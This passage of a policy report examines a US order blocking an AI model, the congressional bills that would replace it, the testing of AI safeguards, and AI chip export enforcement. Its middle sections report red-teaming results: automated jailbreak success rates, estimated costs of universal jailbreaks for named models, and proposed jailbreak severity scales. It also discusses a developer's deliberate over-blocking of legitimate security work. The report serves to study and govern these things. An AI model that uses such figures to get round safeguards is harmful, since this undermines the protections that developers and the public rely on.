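Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, filed suit against the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable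 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.

The Act exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that ordinarily governs court review of agencies. A challenger therefore usually has to argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it weighed the evidence badly. Legion also has to show that the order caused its loss, even though the order did not bar American companies from using the model. Legion would answer that Anthropic had no other practical way to comply.

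No ruling in the case is publicly known. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so it can argue that nothing remains for a judge to vacate. Legion could reply that Lutnick expressly kept the power to reimpose them, and that courts sometimes keep hearing a case when the government has stopped voluntarily and could start again. Unless a court decides this case or a later one, BIS can send another letter on the same legal theory, and the company that receives it will have to decide within hours whether to obey.

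### The powers Congress is considering

Anthropic agreed in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It objected to how the government had done so, and called for a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Members of Congress have since proposed three main versions of such a process, and Anthropic has drafted its own.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three congressional bills. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

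| Proposal | Who may block a model | On what proof |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export controls, for comparison | Commerce Secretary, through BIS | No published standard |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The government, through the new regulator | Danger, with evaluations by independent organisations and no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, by withholding a licence | The developer must win approval before release; independent organisations carry out evaluations |
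| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, judged partly from the government's own tests; serious and immediate danger for emergency orders |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first version in July. That version already included an emergency power, audits and incident reports, but it would have overridden state laws in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later substantial modifications (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Trahan has since dropped the limits on stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

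Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a licence to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's present approach. Under both systems, a model stays off the market until officials approve it. But with a licensing statute, developers would at least know that they needed permission and whom to ask. OpenAI could not find this in any law when it held back GPT-5.6.

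The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal sponsors from both parties, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of its research, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. No other bill goes that far. The June order, by comparison, did nothing to stop Anthropic's American staff from developing a stronger model while Fable 5 was offline.

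On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

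The company had supported a lower bar a few months earlier. In an essay shortly before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment had found "to present unacceptable risks". A model that gives a small group a real chance of making a biological weapon within two years would meet that standard, but a judge might well refuse to call the danger imminent.

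The proposals would probably have treated Fable 5 quite differently. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to present Amazon's report to a judge, and Anthropic could have answered that Haiku 4.5 wrote the same exploit code. The government would almost certainly have lost on that evidence, and Fable 5 would have stayed online. According to Jacobs' statement announcing the bill, the SAFE AI Act's emergency power is meant for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". Lutnick might have claimed that the jailbreak met this test, but he would have had to defend that against a standard written in law. The MONITOR Act would have moved most of the argument to the weeks before 9 June, when testers had not yet found the jailbreak. Since new jailbreaks will keep appearing after release, a licensing law also needs clear rules for suspending a licence.

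The right to appeal matters most where the government can act first. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's decision before the restriction, which protects developers well but could be slow in an emergency. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process" but name no court or time limit. A reasonable compromise would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model at once for a few days, then require the government to show its evidence to a judge, in secret if necessary, to keep the model offline longer. The June controls lasted 18 days without such a hearing.

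A new blocking power would not by itself remove the government's existing power to restrict models through export controls. Unless Congress also says when BIS may use an "is informed" letter against a model, a future administration could use those controls to avoid the new safeguards for developers. The SAFE AI Act also has a timing problem, because its emergency power would start almost immediately while most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the government could use that power until mid-2028 without most of the testing system meant to inform it.

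## Testing whether a safeguard is strong enough

An official who can suspend a model over a jailbreak has to judge how serious the jailbreak is. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had no published standard for this, and AI developers had no common standard. Testers can measure how often a safeguard fails, how much harmless work it blocks and how much effort it takes to bypass, but someone still has to decide which results are good enough.

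### The safety margin

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, which is called a false positive. Better training reduces both mistakes, but some are unavoidable because a hospital's security team and a criminal may ask a model exactly the same question. The developer therefore has to choose which mistake it would rather make.

Anthropic chose to block too much. It sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this zone the safety margin. Fable 5 had a much larger margin at launch than any of the company's earlier models. When the classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In early July Anthropic published the four groups into which it sorts cybersecurity requests:

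| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
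| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it did not intend the block. It intends to block some legitimate requests, such as those from a consultant whom a bank has hired to break into the bank's network, so its false positive rate leaves them out. A regulator should therefore also ask how much legitimate work the policy blocks by design. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a guide from the data company Scale AI (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), advises testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, and to record the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

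### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic also uses the safety margin to sort jailbreaks:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that only the safety margin would have blocked, so the answer is very unlikely to do harm.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help.
- A universal jailbreak gets a wide range of dangerous help with the same technique.

On 30 June, Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far as minor, including the one Amazon found. Earlier that month, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

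Such disputes are hard to settle without numbers in the definitions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. A technique that worked on 60% of them would not meet this definition but could easily count as a "wide range" under Anthropic's. When a developer reports that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, readers need to know which definition it used.

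### What a 99% success rate means

Anthropic says the classifier it trained after the June order blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more.

The 99% applies to one known technique, so it doesn't estimate how often the classifier stops harmful requests in general. The figure's reliability also depends on the number of tests. If the classifier blocked 199 of 200 attempts, the true failure rate could still be above 2%, but if it blocked 9,950 of 10,000, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 0.6%.

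Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. Suppose a classifier really fails 1% of the time. The chance that it passes 300 independent tests without a single failure is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests is just under 5%. So after 300 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Testers can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of clean tests. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 clean tests.

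The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single test, because a classifier that recognises one version will probably recognise the rest. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier with a 1% failure rate therefore needs support from other measures, such as monitoring that detects repeated attempts and closes the account. A 2025 safeguards report by Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside its classifiers. A regulator should also test how quickly these measures work.

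### The cost of false positives

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false positive rate affects many innocent users. Take 10 million requests, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- Correct flags: 10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900
- False positives: 9,990,000 × 0.02 = 199,800
- All flags: 9,900 + 199,800 = 209,700
- Share of flags that are correct: 9,900 ÷ 209,700 ≈ 4.7%

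About one flag in 21 is correct. This may be acceptable if the only consequence of a flag is that a weaker model answers, but such flags would be a very poor basis for closing accounts or calling the police.

The same sums show what a safety margin costs. The other two settings below are also invented:

| Margin | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of flags that are correct |
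|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 500 | 49,950 | 16.0% |
| Medium: catches 99%, wrongly flags 2% | 100 | 199,800 | 4.7% |
| Wide: catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 5% | 10 | 499,500 | 2.0% |

Going from the medium margin to the wide one stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks 299,700 more harmless ones, or 3,330 for each additional harmful request stopped. The wide margin is worth using if each of those 90 requests could lead to an attack on a power grid, but not if they are for information that any search engine would find.

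The blogger thezvi estimates in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5's safeguards triggered on about 5% of ordinary requests. That figure covers biology and AI research as well as cybersecurity. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK called the 5% a false positive rate. For ordinary traffic, the trigger rate and the false positive rate are nearly equal because almost every request is harmless. The same practitioner found that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often, so defenders lost access to the model when they most needed it. thezvi wants the rate cut to 1% and then 0.1%, but points out that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was using the weaker Opus all the time, rather than 5% of the time.

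Developers can screen with less compute by doing it in two stages. Anthropic first checks all traffic with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and needs little compute. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% to computing needs. Suppose the probe passes on 99.5% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the larger classifier then blocks 99.5% of the harmful requests it receives and 20% of the harmless ones. Together they block 99% of harmful requests (0.995 × 0.995) and 2% of harmless ones (0.10 × 0.20), as in the example above. Harmful requests that the probe misses never reach the larger classifier, so testers should ask for each stage's results separately.

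They should also ask where the test requests came from. *FORTRESS* (2025), a public test of safeguards against national security and public safety risks, is a good model because it measures both kinds of mistake by pairing each of its 500 public adversarial prompts with a harmless one. Still, a classifier that wrongly blocked none of the 500 harmless prompts could have a false positive rate of up to 0.6%, or about 60,000 wrongly blocked requests in the 10 million above.

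Tests on real traffic are larger and more realistic, but they can miss the same requests that the developer's own monitoring misses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes a test on requests to find software flaws. The sample came from traffic that the company's monitoring probes had picked up, so it excluded any requests the probes had overlooked. A language model then labelled the sampled requests. The system card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Part of that drop comes from a policy change, since the new classifiers let anyone look for flaws in source code, the version of a program that programmers write.

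### Testing against a determined attacker

Safeguards that block every direct request can still fail when someone tries to get past them. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in Anthropic's tests when no evasion was attempted. When an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get past them, it succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says most of these tasks were simple and that it had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

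An attack rate of this kind depends on the attacker's skill. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that by January 2026, Anthropic's testers had spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on one of its defences without finding a universal jailbreak. The shortcut above would put the failure rate below 0.002%, but only if future attempts resemble past ones. In February, UK AISI developed a much stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

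FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with its automated toolkit. In July it ran the same attacks against four models:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

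These figures are more useful to a regulator than a success rate because they compare developers on the same terms. They also show how much protection the weaker models lacked, even though FAR.AI says that known defences exist for every weakness it found. They are much less informative about skilled attackers, who can learn from each attempt. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, its chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-wrote an essay noting that someone had already found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks (Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

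### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a common scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies, has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

The table applies the draft to two invented cases. In case A, a jailbroken model finds an old flaw in a web program that free scanning tools also find. In case B, someone posts a prompt online that makes a model give expert-level help with every kind of cyberattack.

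| Criterion | What raises the score | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than with existing tools | 0 | Highest: it speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and tasks | Not scored | Highest: it works on every kind of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Not scored | Highest: it works the first time |
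| Discoverability | The technique is easy to obtain | Not scored | Highest: it is already public |
| Level | | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Case A would be CJS-0 even if the prompt were public and anyone could use it, because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. Case B resembles Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak, described in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). If a trusted researcher had needed months to find the technique in case B and kept it confidential, the case would score zero for discoverability and its total score would be lower.

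Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because no quick fix exists, or because a technique that works on only one target has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. This guards against underrating a jailbreak once scoring is under way, but the draft does less to stop an assessor from setting the capability gain at zero at the start.

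Anthropic was still using the four criteria in September, when it said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement does not rule out that someone had found one rated high. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and have urged other developers to join the work and extend it to other dangers. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a later version of the scale or of another developer grading its own jailbreaks this way.

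### Comparison with the scale for software flaws

Anthropic cites as a precedent the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. According to CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*, CVSS scores run from 0 to 10 and use the same five labels, from none to critical, with critical starting at 9.0.

CVSS rates the flaw itself, while Anthropic's CJS rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used software, has a CVSS score of 10, as IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* notes. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it before then would have been severe on Anthropic's scale. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. CVSS scores can change too. The official specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*,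 lowers a score if nobody has exploited the flaw or published a way to do so, but not just because more people can find the flaw.

Experience with CVSS suggests that a severity score alone is a poor basis for deciding what to do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research that found that using CVSS to choose which flaws to fix worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced federal repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

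A rival scale from CNAS, a Washington think tank, partly fills this gap. Three of its criteria (universality, what the jailbreak unlocks and how widely it can spread) closely match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works for one question, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. Anthropic should add this criterion, because an attacker who gets one forbidden answer still has to carry out the attack, whereas a jailbroken agent might carry out most of it for them.

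### Whether a bypass that weaker models match should count

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0, because less capable models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code. The draft therefore incorporates the position Anthropic took against the government in June.

There is a good case for this position because blocking Fable 5 deprives defenders of a useful tool and does little to stop an attacker who can get the same result from another model.

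It is difficult to decide what an attacker can already do. FAR.AI's results suggest that for $24 an attacker could get dangerous cyber help from Grok 4.5. If the baseline includes everything a jailbroken Grok can do, one developer's weak safeguards reduce the severity score of jailbreaks in other developers' models. Open-weight models could have the same effect. Scale AI tested models with 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. Oathout and colleagues report that the best-performing open-weight model gave a forbidden answer to 44% of the prompts, while the two safest closed models did so for under 1%. Assessors should therefore record which models and tools they used as the baseline, and whether those also needed a jailbreak.

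Before scoring a bypass's capability gain as zero, testers should also try the technique on hard tasks that only the stronger model can do. If it fails on those tasks, the developer can treat fixing the bypass as routine. If it works, the capability gain is above zero, regardless of what the first demonstration produced.

### Who should set the passing mark

Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The pass mark for a safeguard test must therefore allow some failures, and developers currently make most of the decisions about how many. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

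Developers also grade the jailbreaks that others report to them, often by unpublished rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want public grading rules, a right of appeal to an independent expert and eventually a third party that grades reports for the whole industry. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency assess the reports, reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. Resilient Cyber prefers an independent standards body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws.

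CAISI's testing of Fable 5 shows why the assessor needs to publish its results. Anthropic reported that CAISI considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but there is no public CAISI report with the number of tests, the attacks used or the failure rate. The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributed the words to CAISI's researchers, and Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, a claim Anthropic had not made.

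Developers should not decide alone how strong a safeguard must be, because the public bears most of the harm from a missed attack. Security agencies are biased toward blocking too much, since officials are more likely to be blamed for an attack than for thousands of wrongly blocked programmers. After public consultation, a regulator could set limits on both missed attacks and wrongly blocked users. Developers would then design the safeguards, and an independent body would test them.

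FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a sensible starting point. It requires a model to withstand attacks that other developers already defend against, so a company cannot easily argue that the standard is unachievable. FAR.AI stresses that passing does not certify a model as secure. For the most capable models, a regulator could also limit false positives and require a model to withstand a minimum number of hours of expert attack without a critical jailbreak. The regulator should keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

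## Enforcing export controls on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips work earlier than safeguards, which limit what people can do with a finished model. The controls limit who can get enough computing power to train a frontier model or run it for many users. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, before any of the frontier AI laws and promises described so far.

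Chips are easier to control than the other things a developer needs. Anyone can copy a training method or a file of weights in minutes, but a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips, each costing tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia designs most of them and relies on a few manufacturers, so the US government can reach most of the supply. It worries mainly about military use. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that BIS issued in November, advanced models could help a hostile state to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", as a recent executive order requires.)

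Chip controls affect who can build a model but not how they build it, so a licensed buyer may train one with no safeguards.

### Sales to China

In January 2026, the Trump administration relaxed its policy on exports to China of chips below the top of Nvidia's range. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had normally refused licences for these sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

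A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's faster B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and doesn't qualify.

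The exporter must show that American customers have enough supply. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips, and the buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States. If 200,000 H200s were shipped for American use, up to 100,000 could go to China and Macau.

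Chips made in Taiwan therefore enter the United States before they go to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff on entry, so it now earns money from sales that it also has to police. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, links the tariff to President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that the government would take a quarter of the revenue.

### The November rule on data centres abroad

In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their foreign subsidiaries. But the companies could legally rent the same chips in data centres owned by others. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began to map this rental business in August, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

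The rule that followed took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but BIS has to enforce it.

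In the table, "Chinese company" means a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or Macau. The same rules apply to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

| Who gets the chips | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company in China, H200 or weaker | Licence needed; case-by-case review with the January conditions |
| A Chinese company in China, faster chips | Licence needed; BIS normally refuses |
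| A Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | Licence needed |
| Any data centre abroad that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed; case-by-case review, with an exception for commercial recommender systems |
| Other companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed because of the risk of diversion |
| A US-headquartered company in one of those five countries | No licence needed on account of the country, but the exporter must report |

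"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Running all year at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, those chips would perform roughly 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk and a tenth of California's threshold. The limit thus allows modest rentals but not frontier training. A Chinese developer could try to rent just under 760 chips at each of several unconnected sites, but this would work much better for serving users than for training, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly.

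The rule attaches the licence requirement to the chips rather than to the renter's use of them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to such a data centre. An operator that later starts renting to Chinese companies also needs one, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. This puts the rule on firmer legal ground than the June order against Anthropic, which depended on whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The rule is more aggressive about some earlier deployments, and Morrison Foerster call its assertions about their legal status "contestable".

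Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is being unable to buy more chips.

The rule covers only exports and transfers abroad. A Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

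### One shipment, from order to penalty

In a hypothetical order, a dealer in California sells 100 servers, each with eight H200 chips, to a company in Malaysia for $400,000 per server, or $40 million in all.

The dealer first classifies the goods. Advanced AI chips have the export control number 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. American chips built into a foreign-made server are still subject to the November rule, however small their share of the server's value.

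The dealer needs a licence to export the chips to Malaysia unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. If the dealer knows that the buyer will rent all 800 chips to a Chinese developer, it would need a licence whichever country the chips are going to, because their combined performance is 12.6 million TPP (800 × 15,800). In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so avoiding questions does not protect the dealer. The November rule also requires exporters and data centres to look into who owns or controls their customers.

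The exemption for American companies depends on exporters knowing who owns or controls those companies, which may be difficult. CBS found Chinese-owned companies based in the United States that had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

After delivery, an official or the manufacturer can visit the data centre and count the servers, but a count can miss fakes. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed US inspectors replica servers after sending the real ones to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Inspectors should therefore switch machines on, read the serial numbers from the chips and compare them with the exporter's records.

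Suppose the Malaysian company keeps 75 servers for visitors to see and resells 25 to a buyer in China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes the usual methods as using companies that look legitimate, shipping through Southeast Asia and relabeling the goods. Investigators may find the resale through a tip, a customs check or a mismatch in the paperwork, but BIS has little money compared with the trade it polices, according to Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026).

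If investigators do find it, BIS can fine the seller up to twice the value of the transaction and ban it from exporting. For wilful violations, prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison. Recent cases involve large sums:

| Defendants | Value of the goods | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Shuwei Shao | About $2.5 billion | Liaw and Chang charged in March 2026, Shao added on 8 December |
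| Greg Lui | More than $300 million | Arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas in October 2025 |

The first amount comes from Viviani (2026), *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*. The second comes from the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Lui used false paperwork and shipped through third countries, and the FBI says he sold to the Chinese government. Only the defendants in the third case have admitted guilt.

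### Nvidia's testimony to the Senate

Some of the servers in the New York case allegedly went to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed was also a large Nvidia customer. A former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

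Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, five days before the new indictment. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying when Nvidia said earlier that it had found no evidence of diversion. He denied lying and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

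Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his opening statement, he said he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them or would do so. This claim is narrower than compliance, because a seller who ignores a high probability of diversion can break the law even without believing that diversion is happening. The outcome may depend on what Nvidia's staff noticed and when. Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres, where Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment.

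That decision counts in Nvidia's favour because the company inspected a major customer and then gave up the sales. Investigators will want to know whether there were earlier warnings. The indictment does not charge Nvidia, and nobody has yet tested its claim in court.

In his opening statement, the Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

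### How many chips get through

A 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because any estimate that starts from known cases has to include a guess about the unknown ones.

SemiAnalysis works mainly from supply chain data. Nanos and colleagues estimate that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They give no upper limit or margin of error. If each chip needs 1 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is equivalent to 750,000 to 1.5 million chips.

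Their public evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped. A Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. The gap therefore shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but not that they contain restricted chips.

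Nanos and colleagues look at the prices of servers from Indonesia and Malaysia, which average $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost. They put the value of these servers at $11 billion or more in 2026. At those prices, that would buy about 24,000 to 31,000 servers, or roughly 200,000 to 250,000 chips if each server holds eight.

This is good evidence of a large trade in AI servers, but weaker evidence of its exact size. The trade category includes ordinary servers, and any H200s sold under the January policy would also appear in the Chinese import figures. But the $11 billion leaves out chips that reach China from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest route. Outsiders can check the trade figures but not the 1.5 gigawatts, because SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data only to subscribers.

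The estimates cover different years and routes, so they don't show how fast smuggling has grown. Both are compatible with well over 100,000 smuggled chips a year.

### When a fine deters

The 25 servers that the Malaysian company resold in the invented case were worth $10 million. Suppose that it made a profit of $3 million. The maximum fine is twice the value, or $20 million. If *p* is the chance of being caught and fined, the expected gain in millions of dollars is:

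3 − 20*p*

The seller's expected profit falls to zero when *p* is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. Below that, a seller who cares only about money gains on average from breaking the law. At 10%, the fine costs an average of $2 million per deal, and the seller still expects to make $1 million.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
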